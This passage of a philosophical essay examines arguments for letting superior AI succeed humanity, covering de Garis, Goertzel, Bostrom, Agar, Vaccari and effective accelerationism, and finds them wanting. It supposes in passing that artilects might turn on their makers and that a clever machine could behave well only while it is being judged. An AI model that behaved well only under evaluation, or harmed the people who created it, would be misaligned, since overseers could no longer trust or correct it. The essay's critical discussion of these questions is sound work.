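Suppose, though, that an artilect did have 10²⁴ times our ability, in some sense that everyone accepted. We would still need a scale to convert that ability into value. On a proportional scale, twice the ability means twice the value. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in ability adds the same amount of value. If an ordinary human counts as 1 and each tenfold increase adds 1, an artilect counts as 1 + 24 = 25. Other scales, such as the square root or cube root of ability, lie between these two. The table compares one artilect with eight billion people, each worth 1.

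| How value depends on ability | Value of one artilect | Which is worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10²⁴ | the artilect, by 125 trillion times |
| Square root | 10¹² | the artilect, by 125 times |
| Cube root | 10⁸ | humanity, by 80 times |
| Logarithmic | 25 | humanity, by 320 million times |

The answer changes somewhere between the square root and the cube root, and no one has intuitions fine enough to choose between them. It also depends on which of de Garis's figures we use. With his figure of 10³⁶ for an asteroid, the cube root result also favours the artilect. The logarithmic result barely changes, because the artilect's value goes from 25 to 37.

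Counting future generations doesn't change the result on the proportional scale. If eight billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, that would make about 10¹⁷ lives, together worth only a ten-millionth of one artilect. So the conclusion holds on the proportional scale and fails on the logarithmic one, and facts about machines make very little difference either way.

De Garis doesn't defend the proportional scale. He puts the word "worth" in quotation marks, and his figure changes from one text to another. In 2001 he wrote that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion humans in the draft's first chapter and a trillion trillion trillion in the February essay, a trillion times as many. A gap that large suggests that neither figure comes from a measurement.

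De Garis's big picture argument, that humans are negligible on a cosmic scale, does not supply a defence, because an artilect the size of an asteroid would also be negligible among a trillion trillion stars. He adds that the universe wouldn't care if we died out, which is true, but it wouldn't care if the artilects did either. If worth depends on cosmic size or cosmic concern, neither we nor the artilects have much, if any. If it depends on something else, the number of stars is irrelevant.

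Our attitude to insects does not justify ranking artilects above us by their bit rate. De Garis often remarks that we swat mosquitoes without a thought, and supposes that an artilect might regard us in the same way. A mosquito has about 200,000 neurons and a human, on his figure, has 100 billion. If value were proportional to neurons, a human would be worth about 500,000 mosquitoes, and it would be wrong to spray a swamp containing a million of them to save one child from malaria. Hardly anyone believes that. Most of us would treat the mosquitoes as Parfit treated his lizards, and deny that any number of them could outweigh the child. Artilects might matter more than us in the same way, but a higher bit rate would be no evidence of it.

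In his 1989 essay, de Garis also asked how an artilect that changes its own highest-level circuits could judge whether the change was an improvement. Nothing in the machine stands above those circuits. Living things face the same problem, he wrote, and their test of quality is survival, so survival may be the only test available to an artilect too. By that test, a millionfold improvement might mean only that the artilect had become much harder to destroy. The test would be as self-validating as Sutton's "whoever wins".

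### When the attempt might fail

The comparison so far has assumed that the artilect gets built. But de Garis's own scenario includes wars that the Terrans win, in which billions of people die and no artilect is built.

On the proportional scale this hardly matters. Even if trying to build an artilect were certain to kill eight billion people, the attempt would be worth making, in expectation, if its chance of success were better than eight in a thousand trillion. On the logarithmic scale, even guaranteed success would justify at most a one in 320 million risk of extinction. The choice of scale therefore also determines which risks are acceptable, and the proportional scale justifies practically any recklessness.

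A Cosmist might reply that she doesn't have to prove the proportional scale, because a modest chance that it's right is enough. But the result of that argument depends on the unit she counts in. Suppose she considers the proportional and logarithmic scales equally likely. If she counts in human lives, the artilect is worth 10²⁴ on the proportional scale and 25 on the logarithmic one. The average is about 5 × 10²³, far more than all of humanity. If she counts in artilects, humanity is worth practically nothing on the proportional scale and 320 million on the logarithmic one. The average is 160 million, so humanity is worth far more than the artilect.

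Counting in human lives has some merit, since those are the only lives we know at first hand. But a Cosmist who insists on it will have to sacrifice her artilects for a tiny chance of creating any being that somebody describes as worth 10⁴⁸ people, and the same argument can be repeated with ever larger numbers.

Even someone who accepts de Garis's scale has a reason to wait. He thinks an artilect could live for billions of years. If it lived for one billion, creating it a century later would shorten its life by one part in ten million. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than that, for instance by giving the two sides time to settle their dispute without a war. De Garis can't object that a pause might become permanent, because he says the dream of building artilects would survive even the extermination of every Cosmist.

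### Goertzel's joy, growth and choice

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped found the conference series where de Garis presented his 2008 paper, uses the word "cosmism" for a much gentler outlook. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he builds a practical philosophy on the values of joy, growth and choice. By growth he means, roughly, the continual appearance of new patterns in the universe. The book lists ten convictions, which Goertzel credits mostly to the futurist Giulio Prisco. One is that people will merge with technology, and that some will remain human, with far more options than we have, while others will grow into new kinds of mind.

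Goertzel took the name from Russian Cosmism, a loose movement of philosophers and scientists in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries who hoped that humanity would use science to conquer death and settle space. Its founding figure, the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fyodorov, thought that mankind's common task was to bring all its dead ancestors back to life, and he wanted to settle other planets partly to give them somewhere to live. He expected later generations to work for earlier ones, while de Garis's Cosmists would let living people die for the sake of humanity's successors.

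Growth alone would be a capability criterion much like de Garis's, so it matters whether joy and choice limit it. Joy does to some extent, because somebody has to feel it. An artilect that processed 10⁴⁰ bits a second and felt nothing would have no joy. But joy doesn't protect humans in particular. If we simply added up everyone's joy, a sufficiently joyful machine would be Nozick's utility monster, and humanity would again count for almost nothing.

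How far choice restrains growth depends on what valuing choice means. Suppose a town wants to flood a valley for a reservoir, and one farmer refuses to sell. If valuing choice means respecting his refusal, the town has to look elsewhere. If it means producing as much choice as possible, the town can flood his farm, because thousands of people with running water will gain more options than he loses. On the first reading, Goertzel's cosmism rules out de Garis's bargain, since the Terrans refuse it. On the second, it could support the bargain, because a posthuman mind would have more to choose from than any of us.

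The first reading fits better with Goertzel's expectation that some people will stay human. It still leaves a conflict between Cosmists who choose to build artilects and Terrans who choose not to live with the danger. A man who stores dynamite in his cellar and the neighbours who ask him to stop are both exercising choice, so we need a rule about imposing risks on other people, and most such rules favour the neighbours.

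De Garis would say that this is naive, because people would change at different speeds and those left behind would be terrified. Goertzel's defenders could point to the Amish, who live without much modern technology among neighbours who use it. But the Amish are a minority and don't control the police, so their way of life survives partly because their neighbours obey laws that protect Amish farms. Ordinary humans among superhuman minds would be more exposed than the Amish are, so choice would restrain growth only if the fastest-growing minds went on valuing choice.

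Joy, growth and choice also seem to allow some rather empty successors. A trillion blissful minds might freely choose to spend eternity inventing new wallpaper designs. They would have joy and choice, and would never stop producing new patterns. They would be a better prospect than an unfeeling artilect, but many people would want to know whether they love anyone, or understand anything besides wallpaper, before letting them replace humanity.

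### Geraci on AI as apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, de Garis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others inherited the structure of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Those texts divide the world sharply into good and bad. Their writers feel alienated in it and look forward to a transcendent new world whose inhabitants will have purified bodies. In Geraci's reading, Moravec and the others look to intelligent machines for both the new world and the new bodies.

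De Garis fits much of this description. He predicts a final war between two camps and immortal beings made out of asteroids, and he considers human lives "puny". He also calls Cosmism a religion and hopes to be its prophet. He fits badly in one respect, because apocalypses were written to console the faithful, who would be saved, and de Garis does not promise his followers salvation. He says that the artilects might turn on their makers. Moravec and Kurzweil, who expect human minds to live on in machines, fit the pattern much better.

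The resemblance doesn't show that any of these people is wrong. Witnesses to the first atomic explosion in 1945 described it in scriptural language, and the physics was still correct. Geraci also suggests that grand promises bring researchers prestige and money. De Garis was a founder member of Artilect Productions, a film company that he hoped would make a movie to frighten the public about these ideas. Such incentives are a reason to check his forecasts against those of people with less to gain, but they have no bearing on whether value rises in proportion to ability.

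Geraci's reading weakens de Garis's case more when de Garis offers awe as a reason for building artilects. De Garis has a low opinion of traditional religion, partly because thousands of cultures have invented gods and their beliefs contradict one another. On his account, people have felt religious awe towards thousands of things that didn't exist, so awe is a poor guide to what deserves worship. He answers that artilects differ from the old gods because science allows them, but that shows only that they could exist. Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm wider than the Earth, exists and inspires awe, but it isn't worth a single human life.

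## Bostrom on posthuman capacities and undiscovered goods

De Garis wants people to make way for artilects because artilects would be vast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a better reason for wanting minds greater than ours. He thinks they might enjoy goods no human can. He argues that people could benefit from becoming such minds, not that such minds should replace people. But a defender of succession could borrow his argument, which is probably the strongest philosophical case for expanding the capacity to value.

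As a transhumanist, Bostrom thinks people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In his essay "Transhumanist Values" (2003), he suggested that some goods may lie beyond what human minds can grasp, as music lies beyond other animals. A dog lying under a piano hears every note of a Bach fugue, but it doesn't hear one voice answering another. The dog can't know that it is missing anything, and we may be in the same position with other kinds of goods.

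In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom later made the point with a story about a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and the sea stretching to the horizon. Nobody has explored this land, but the villagers could reasonably suppose that so large an area contains something valuable. Bostrom compares the valley to the ways of living open to someone with human capacities. He thinks assuming that these already include all the best ways to live would show a lack of imagination.

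### Good to be and good to become

Bostrom calls someone posthuman if she has at least one "general central capacity" far beyond what any human could now reach without new technology. The three he lists are healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy and active; cognition, which covers memory and reasoning as well as the appreciation of things like music and humour; and emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond to it with "appropriate affect". A woman who was still fit at 300 would therefore be posthuman even if her mind was ordinary.

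Much of Bostrom's case for these capacities rests on the judgment of people who already have a lot of them. Most healthy 90-year-olds want another year of life, and they know more about being 90 than a 20-year-old does. Gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as everyone else. Money is different, because an extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper. If improving these capacities remains valuable all the way up the human range, it would be odd if it stopped being valuable exactly at the top.

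Bostrom admits that gifted musicians may have become so good because they always wanted to improve, in which case their keenness is weak evidence of what improvement is worth. He also distrusts some of what people say about their own wishes. In a survey he cites, only 27 per cent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent thought reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol. He suspects the second question felt more like a real choice. He offers this evidence as provisional support that further information could overturn.

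Even if it is good to be posthuman, it may not be good for a particular person to become posthuman. Bostrom illustrates this with Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. If a scientist gradually turned Bloggs into Haydn, Bloggs would lose his memories, his aims and his personality. He might cease to exist and be replaced by a second Haydn, which would be bad for him.

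Bostrom thinks a person could avoid this when becoming posthuman. The change would be safest if it happened slowly, added new capacities without removing old ones, and had her free consent at each step. She would also keep her memories, many of her desires and her friends. He compares becoming posthuman to growing up. You have far greater mental powers than you had as a baby and don't remember being one, yet nobody thinks growing up was a misfortune for you.

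### Values we cannot yet appreciate

Bostrom borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis on which someone might value a good they have never experienced. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis proposed that our values are the things we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. Roughly, as Bostrom explains the theory, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when you are perfectly acquainted with the thing and thinking as clearly as possible. By this definition, a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them.

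Suppose Tom grew up without music and has never heard Bach's Mass in B Minor. If he would love it once he knew it well, and would be glad to love it, then it is already among his values, even if he doesn't know it exists. Bostrom extends the idea to goods that Tom could appreciate only with a better brain. These may also be among his values now, though he can't experience them until he becomes posthuman.

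Lewis's theory makes value depend on how *we* are disposed to respond, so something isn't a value for us merely because posthumans adore it.

Nicholas Agar, the philosopher who opposed creating beings of higher moral status than ours, thinks Bostrom misread Lewis. In *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007), an exchange of letters, Agar argues that Lewis was trying to find out what our values are now, and that his ideal conditions don't include changing us. Agar gives the example of a drunk woman who says she wants to drive home. If she vividly imagined the drive, she would see the danger and no longer want to. The danger comes from the limits of human reflexes, so it is irrelevant that a perfect being could drive safely when drunk. Agar thinks posthuman taste in music is just as irrelevant to what humans value.

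This seems right about the cases that need a new brain. Tom can get to know the Mass by listening to it, but if he first needs surgery, the person who loves the music afterwards has different dispositions, and we no longer learn what Tom was disposed to value. Heroin would also give him new desires, and we wouldn't learn it from those either. Murphy (1999) reports a similar objection from the philosopher Connie Rosati, who held that learning enough to compare whole ways of life would change a person so much that her new desires would have no authority over the old ones.

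One repair is to say that a person's good is what her fully informed self would want for her uninformed self, a version of the desire theory that Hurka (2014) describes in *Value Theory*. This helps to separate music from heroin, since many addicts would tell their younger selves to stay away from the drug. But Tom's improved self might advise surgery only because of tastes the surgery gave him. If the adviser considers only what Tom cared about beforehand, the advice is trustworthy, but it will recommend new goods only so far as they serve his old concerns.

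In his reply in the letters, Bostrom says we needn't defer to posthuman opinion, because we already hold some values that only posthumans could fully realise. Most of us, for example, want to avoid cancer, and that doesn't change at 70. If nobody died of disease and other causes of death stayed the same, he says, people would live about 1,000 years on average. This is a good argument for more health, which we already understand, but a much weaker one for goods that nobody has discovered.

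### From becoming to being replaced

Bostrom's paper is about whether people would benefit from gaining posthuman capacities, rather than about replacing them with more capable beings. A man who is losing his hearing benefits if a surgeon restores it, but not if the concert hall gives his seat to someone with perfect hearing. Bostrom defines the value of a life as how good it is for the person living it, and he sets aside possible conflicts between humans and posthumans. He also limits his conclusion to posthuman capacities that people obtain without deeply immoral means.

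So Bostrom's argument does not by itself support replacing humanity with machines. A factory-built machine would have none of Bloggs's memories, friends or plans, and Bloggs would have chosen none of the steps that led to it. It would be even less of a continuation of him than the second Haydn, who at least began as Bloggs.

A defender of succession could try using Lewis's theory instead, because it isn't restricted to what is good for the person doing the valuing. Someone can value the survival of a rainforest she will never visit. Perhaps, if we knew a posthuman civilisation as well as we know our own, we would value its existence even without us in it. This is the most promising way to derive a successor criterion from Bostrom's claim, and it would make the test what we are disposed to value.

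But the ideal conditions would have to include full acquaintance with what the succession would displace, such as the friendships that would end and the children who would never be born. A person can value the rainforest without being willing to lose her village for it. Lewis also lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his definition raises. If some people would value such a succession and others would not, it is a value only for the first group, and the theory gives the second group no reason to give way.

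Succession might be gentler if parents chose posthuman children, generation after generation, until no ordinary humans were left. Nobody would have to die early or lose anything by force. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar agrees that such children would not be objectively inferior. But he sees nothing wrong with preferring human children, since some parents would not want a child who found them "contemptibly primitive". He thinks people should have posthuman children if that were the only way to avoid an apocalypse. Otherwise, he leaves the choice to the parents' own values, and Bostrom's argument gives them no duty to choose against those values.

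### A thousand new kinds of cruelty

Some advocates of succession, including Faggella, put great weight on discovering new kinds of value. So it matters whether a wider capacity to value is good in itself or only when the things valued are worth valuing.

Hurka (2001), in *Virtue, vice and value*, develops an account of virtue that Moore, Ross, Brentano and Rashdall also accepted in some form. According to a review in the magazine Books in Canada, his basic goods are pleasure, knowledge and achievement, and his basic evils are pain, false belief and failure. He then assigns value to people's attitudes towards these things. One such attitude is love, which means desiring something, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it for its own sake.

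| | Towards something good, such as a friend's recovery | Towards something evil, such as a stranger's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Loving it | good | evil |
| Hating it | evil | good |

The rules apply to their own results. Loving a friend's recovery is good, so being pleased that someone else loves it is also good, as when a mother is glad of her son's kindness. Hurka holds that the virtues are appropriate attitudes of this sort.

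A mind could care about everything a decent person cares about and also delight in a thousand kinds of cruelty that no human has thought of. If a decent person cares about fifty kinds of things, this mind would care about 1,050, so its capacity to value, judged by breadth, would be 21 times ours. On Hurka's account, the extra thousand count against it, because each is a new way of loving evil.

If a wide capacity to value were good in itself, learning to enjoy a new cruelty would be at least a partial improvement, which hardly anyone believes. A hedonist might have to accept it, since on her theory a torturer's pleasure makes the situation better than if he felt nothing. Hurka agrees that the pleasure has some value as pleasure, but unlike the hedonist, he also counts enjoying someone's pain as an evil.

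The mind's delight in cruelty wouldn't count in its favour even if, as its defenders might say, it only imagines the cruelty and nobody gets hurt. Such a mind would be far less dangerous than one that acts its cruelty out, and we should certainly prefer it. A novelist who writes well about torture is different, because she usually values the story or an understanding of the people in it, and she may hate the torture more than her readers do.

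A mind with many interests can have vices other than cruelty. Hurka's paper *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2001) distinguishes pure vices such as malice from vices of indifference, such as callousness, and vices of disproportion. A civilisation that loved many things we can't imagine but felt nothing when a town full of people burned down would be callous. If it grieved slightly for the town, but less than for a flaw in one of its sculptures, its concerns would be out of proportion. Successors who cleared humans away to pursue new goods would probably have one of these vices.

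A wider capacity to value could still be useful, as good eyesight is. A mind that can respond to more things has more chances to love both good and evil. How much we should want a mind to have that capacity therefore depends on how we expect the mind to use it.

Hurka's account doesn't fit easily with Lewis's theory. He thinks that value should guide desire, so the cruel mind is making a mistake. For Lewis, value depends on dispositions, and the cruel mind may have no disposition that counts against cruelty, even on reflection. We can still condemn it by our own values, which include concern for its victims. But someone who relies on Lewis to introduce undiscovered goods can't claim that a posthuman who loves the wrong things has overlooked a fact.

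Bostrom's definition of a posthuman draws on both ideas. "Appropriate affect" implies that some responses fit their objects and others don't, which is close to Hurka's view and to what Moore said about enjoying beauty. If every posthuman had to excel at this, the cruel mind wouldn't qualify. But the definition requires only one posthuman capacity, so a being with superb cognition and no decent feelings would be posthuman too. Bostrom accepts this. He says that some posthuman lives would be wretched and horrible, and claims only that others would be very good. That claim is enough for his paper, but not for a criterion that has to tell good successors from bad ones.

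### Agar on what we would give up

Agar compares Bostrom to someone who buys a house "sight unseen", because Bostrom is ready to exchange wonderful human experiences for posthuman ones that nobody has had. Agar says that to justify the exchange, Bostrom needs a theory on which posthuman experiences are objectively better, and that Lewis's is not such a theory. Agar also thinks that new capacities can remove values as well as add them. A posthuman with a dog's sense of smell might savour the scent of dog excrement, and we have no reason to want our children to share that pleasure.

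Bostrom answers that people who gain new goods needn't lose the old ones. Someone who has learned to love Schoenberg's difficult modern music can still enjoy a folk song. This is often true, but it depends on why we value the thing. Agar gives the example of Jane Austen, whose novels we value partly because they teach us about people like ourselves. A being whose friendships no longer resembled ours might still admire her sentences, but it would read about her characters more as we read about the courtship of birds.

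Agar also challenges the comparison with growing up. Parents rightly stop an eight-year-old from getting married, because her adult self will know better. Agar thinks the adult's judgment has this authority because most children want to grow up. If an adult has no plans to become posthuman, there is no future posthuman self whose judgment she must respect. He also denies that gradual change is always harmless, since dementia is unwelcome even when it comes on slowly.

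Dementia takes capacities away, whereas Bostrom proposes adding them, so the comparison proves little about enhancement. But the point about authority seems sound. Agar says that becoming a posthuman or a chimpanzee would be imprudent for him, given what he cares about. He doesn't say that posthumans would be worse than us, or even that chimpanzees are. Bostrom could still be right for people who care about different things.

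### Vaccari on reasons nobody can describe

The philosopher Andrés Vaccari goes further in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), arguing that the promise of posthumanity gives nobody a reason to pursue it. He points out that he could agree to go kite-surfing without having tried it, because he can say what would be good about it. It is fun and fairly safe, and he likes flying. But if nobody can say what is good about a posthuman experience, he argues, its supposed value can't be a reason to pursue it, because an unknown can't be a reason for anything.

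This claim is too strong. A prospector may sensibly search a mountain without knowing which mineral she will find, and the tribe in Bostrom's valley may likewise send out scouts. The tribe has a reason to explore, which is easy to mistake for a reason to move.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose every possible way of life gets a random score between 0 and 100. If we know of nine ways of life, the best will score about 90 on average and the worst about 10. If we know of 99, the best will score about 99 and the worst about 1. But we should still expect the average way of life to score 50, however many we discover. Discovering more helps only if we can tell which are good and move to those. Real ways of life don't get their scores at random, but the size of the unexplored space, which Bostrom appeals to, isn't enough to show that we would do better there.

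Scouts can also come home. Replacing humanity would be like moving the whole tribe over the ridge and flooding the valley behind them.

Vaccari adds that nobody can calculate the outcome, because posthumanity would result from countless decisions by people with different values. Those who agree to it don't know what they are agreeing to. The same is true of founding a country, and founders deal with it by letting later generations amend the constitution. So the objection seems weaker against enhancement that people can regulate and sometimes reverse than against a single handover to machines.

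Vaccari's most useful objection is that only the virtuous use of a capacity reliably produces benefit. He takes it from a book on genetics and justice by Buchanan and three colleagues, who imagined a woman called Cynthia. She is unusually good at understanding other people's feelings and could have been an excellent social worker. Instead she is a con artist who sells non-existent properties to vulnerable retirees, so more empathy of this kind would make her better at stealing.

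Bostrom can reply that he calls capacities valuable in the sense that money and health are, because they normally make a life better, even though having money may get someone robbed and murdered. That seems a fair reply for an enhanced person in an ordinary society, since most people who understand others well don't defraud pensioners, and the police can catch many of those who do. But a successor civilisation would have no higher authority to police it. The reply also depends on what is normal for minds of a new kind, and Bostrom's own example of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips suggests that we may learn little about this from what is normal for humans.

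### Judging goods we cannot grasp

John Stuart Mill advised asking people who know both of the things being compared, and Bostrom applies this method to old age. He also notes that many able-bodied people think they would rather die than become paraplegic, while most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. But experience sometimes corrupts the person judging, and Bostrom says there may be no reason to defer to a posthuman who is highly intelligent but morally corrupt.

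If a machine tells us about a good beyond our understanding, we could first check whether it cares about things we understand well, such as pain and friendship. A woman born deaf could judge the value of music in a similar way. People cross a city to hear music, but addicts also cross a city for heroin, so she should be more impressed that music lovers mostly keep their friends, their jobs and their concern for other people. If the machine is cruel or callous about pain and friendship, we have no reason to trust it about the new good. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a clever machine could behave well for as long as it was being judged, and a kind one could still be wrong about the new good.

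A second method is to proceed by small steps. Volunteers could acquire a slightly wider range of feeling, keep all their old capacities, and tell everyone else what they found. If they thought it worthwhile, others could join them, and some might go a little further. Each group would be close enough to the one before for the two to understand each other. But the hundredth group might approve of something that would have horrified the first, even if every group in between found its own step reasonable.

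The best safeguard is to keep asking people at the start of the chain. They wouldn't understand every new delight, but they could notice if the later groups had become indifferent to suffering or had stopped visiting their parents. They could also say whether the reports still described anything they would want for themselves or their children. This check needs ordinary humans who are alive and free to object, so anyone who replaced humanity to gain undiscovered goods would lose the best way to find out whether those goods were real.

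## Effective accelerationism and the appeal to entropy

Bostrom leaves people to judge whether new ways of life are worth having, but effective accelerationists think physics already favours building larger and more intelligent civilisations as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. Supporters shorten its name to e/acc. Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and who founded the chip company Extropic.

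Verdon and another pseudonymous writer published the theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They start from free energy, which is energy that can do work, such as sunlight, food or the charge in a battery. Using free energy turns it into lukewarm heat. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. They claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. On their account, life spreads because more organisms use up free energy faster, and intelligence helps organisms find more of it. They see states and companies as larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to those that use them best.

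Effective accelerationists conclude that we should follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that find and use more free energy. They want governments to leave new technology to the market, and they oppose efforts to slow down AI. They have no particular loyalty to biological life, and they expect intelligence to need other materials to reach the stars. They therefore judge a successor by its capability, ranking civilisations by how much free energy they can find and use.

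### What England's physics shows

Verdon and his co-author credit the physics to Jeremy England, who worked out the least heat that anything must give off when it copies itself while he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A film of a bacterium dividing, if run backwards, would show one of two bacteria falling apart into exactly the food it came from, which practically never happens. The laws that govern individual atoms work equally well in both directions, so the difference comes from the heat that spreads into the surroundings. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, showed that the less likely the reverse process is, the more entropy the forward process must produce.

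He estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat needed to copy itself. For a strand of RNA that copies itself in an hour and lasts about four years, he put the minimum at 7 kilocalories per mole, against the 10 or so that the reaction supplies. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so its minimum would be 16 kilocalories per mole, and the same reaction couldn't copy it that quickly.

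In England's 2013 version, each copying produces entropy of at least ln(g/δ), in units of Boltzmann's constant, where g is the rate at which something copies itself and δ is the rate at which it turns back into its ingredients. With a copy every hour and a reversal every four years, the minimum is ln(35,000), or about 10.5. Copying ten times faster raises it by only 2.3.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that this formula can't link growth to decay as people usually assume. Applied to a population of n replicators, it requires an extra ln(n) of entropy for each copying, so the requirement rises without limit as the population grows, while each copying produces only a finite amount. A dead bacterium turns into waste and not back into broth, and we can't infer the heat needed to make it from how fast it rots. Kolchinsky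 accepts the general physics behind England's result, as does Ruelle (2015), who derived England's basic relation by a different method in *Biology and nonequilibrium*.

Even the undisputed part of England's work sets only a minimum on the heat that self-replication must release. A car that travels at 100 miles an hour must burn at least a certain amount of fuel, but burning fuel outside the engine doesn't make the car go faster. England was impressed by how little heat *E. coli* wastes. He also pointed out that the atoms of a bacterium are no different in kind from the atoms of the sugar it eats. Someone therefore has to decide which arrangements of atoms count as copies before anyone can measure self-replication.

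The e/acc argument relies more on England's later theory of dissipative adaptation. When an outside force keeps pushing particles, some arrangements absorb more energy from it than others. Changes that give off a lot of heat are hard to reverse, so the particles can get stuck in arrangements that are good at absorbing energy. According to the LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, heat given off is only one of four terms in England's equation. The others concern how close an arrangement is to equilibrium, how easily the particles could return from it, and how much the heat varies between routes. Giving off more heat therefore makes an arrangement more likely only if the other terms are equal. The theory also covers only things that receive energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun. As far as anyone knows, the universe receives no energy from outside, so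 the theory doesn't show that the universe as a whole favours anything.

Even a stronger theory wouldn't create a duty, because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Verdon could answer that hardly anyone wants that outcome, whereas many people want a great civilisation. But then people's wants, rather than the universe's tendencies, would be the reason to build it.

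### Counting the Earth's entropy

Suppose we accept entropy as the measure anyway. When an object absorbs heat, its entropy rises by the heat divided by its temperature in kelvins, so the same heat adds more entropy to a cold object than to a hot one.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. The light comes from the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, so it brings in entropy at about 0.2 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin. The Earth radiates the same power back into space as infrared at about 255 K, which carries away entropy at 4.7 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin. The planet therefore produces entropy at the difference between these rates, 4.5 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin.

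These inputs are accurate. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,361 watts per square metre, the planet reflects roughly 30 per cent of it, and a globe would radiate away the rest at 255 K. The ground is warmer, at about 288 K, because much of the infrared escapes from cold air high above it. The calculation assumes that the planet isn't warming or cooling and treats light as ordinary heat. Radiation from a hot body carries a third more entropy than that, which would raise the total to about 6.0 × 10¹⁴. The correction is proportionally the same with or without life, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

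The entropy a planet produces depends on the sunlight it absorbs and the temperature at which it radiates, not on what happens to the energy in between. A leaf turns some sunlight into sugar, and a beetle eats the leaf and gives off the energy as heat. A solar panel runs a cinema, which also gives off heat. A bare rock turns the sunlight straight into heat, but if it absorbs the same sunlight and radiates at the same temperature as a planet full of people, it produces the same entropy.

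Real planets differ in how much light they reflect, but this doesn't particularly raise the entropy production of those with life. The Moon reflects only about 12 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it. If the Earth lost its air, ice and oceans and became as dark as the Moon, it would produce about a fifth more entropy than it does now.

| | Power absorbed (watts) | Temperature it radiates at | Entropy produced (watts per kelvin) |
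|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth today | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 255 K | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| A bare Earth as dark as the Moon | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 270 K | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Machines catching all the Sun's light | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 255 K | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Black dust catching all the Sun's light | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 255 K | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

The result changes if a civilisation releases energy that would otherwise stay stored, such as most of the energy in uranium. The world's nuclear reactors give off roughly 10¹² watts of heat, which adds about 4 × 10⁹ watts per kelvin to Earth's entropy production, or one part in 100,000. Fossil fuels make less difference in the long run, because burning them releases energy from sunlight that plants stored long ago.

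A civilisation that spread into space could produce far more entropy. Nearly all the Sun's light misses the planets, and machines that caught all of it would produce about three billion times as much entropy as the Earth does. No rocky planet could match that, so the e/acc argument has a point here. But a cloud of black dust at the same distance from the Sun would produce just as much if it stayed in place, so if entropy is what matters, the machines are worth no more than the dust.

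Black holes produce more entropy than either. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares letting bacteria multiply on a supply of food with throwing the food into a black hole, and finds that the black hole produces far more entropy, for any realistic black hole. The same holds for stars. By the standard formula, a black hole with the mass of the Sun has about three trillion times as much entropy as the machines in the table would produce in ten billion years. A civilisation that wanted to maximise entropy would therefore drop its star, and then itself, into a black hole.

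### Entropy, utility and feeling

Verdon could reply that he never wanted entropy for its own sake, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives him some support. Near the beginning, the futures it favours are those that turn free energy into entropy. In the passage about the will of the universe, they are those that turn free energy into "utility", a term the text doesn't define. If utility means what is useful to people, human welfare is the standard, and physics determines only how much energy is available. If it means whatever helps a civilisation grow, growth is judged by whether it leads to more growth.

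The text does keep the physical claim partly separate from the moral one. It lists acknowledging the principle and helping to speed it up as two things the movement should do, and it describes e/acc as having faith in the process. It also says that clinging to the human form is a mistake *if* one wants more intelligence in the universe. That condition contains the moral premise, which someone could accept without any thermodynamics or reject while accepting all of England's results.

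Supporters also disagree about who should benefit. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes the investor Garry Tan, who describes e/acc as technological optimism and says its supporters want "as much human abundance as possible". Human abundance requires humans to survive, but Verdon, who calls himself a post-humanist, doesn't include that condition in his theory. So a person can be an effective accelerationist without being an AI successionist, and Tan's version, at least, gives no reason to accept humanity's replacement.

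Verdon and his co-author want the "light" of consciousness to spread to the stars. They do not require a successor to be conscious, but they expect consciousness to appear once intelligence passes a certain scale. They say there is no need to worry about "zombies", highly intelligent systems that feel nothing, because such systems would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage.

They don't explain why a zombie would be at a disadvantage. Philosophers usually define a zombie as something that behaves exactly like a conscious being but has no experiences. Such a zombie would find and burn as much fuel as its conscious twin, so it couldn't be at a disadvantage. If they mean only a clever machine that feels nothing, the claim could be true, but it needs evidence. A pocket calculator does arithmetic on far less power than a human brain uses, and nobody thinks its lack of feeling puts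 it at a disadvantage.

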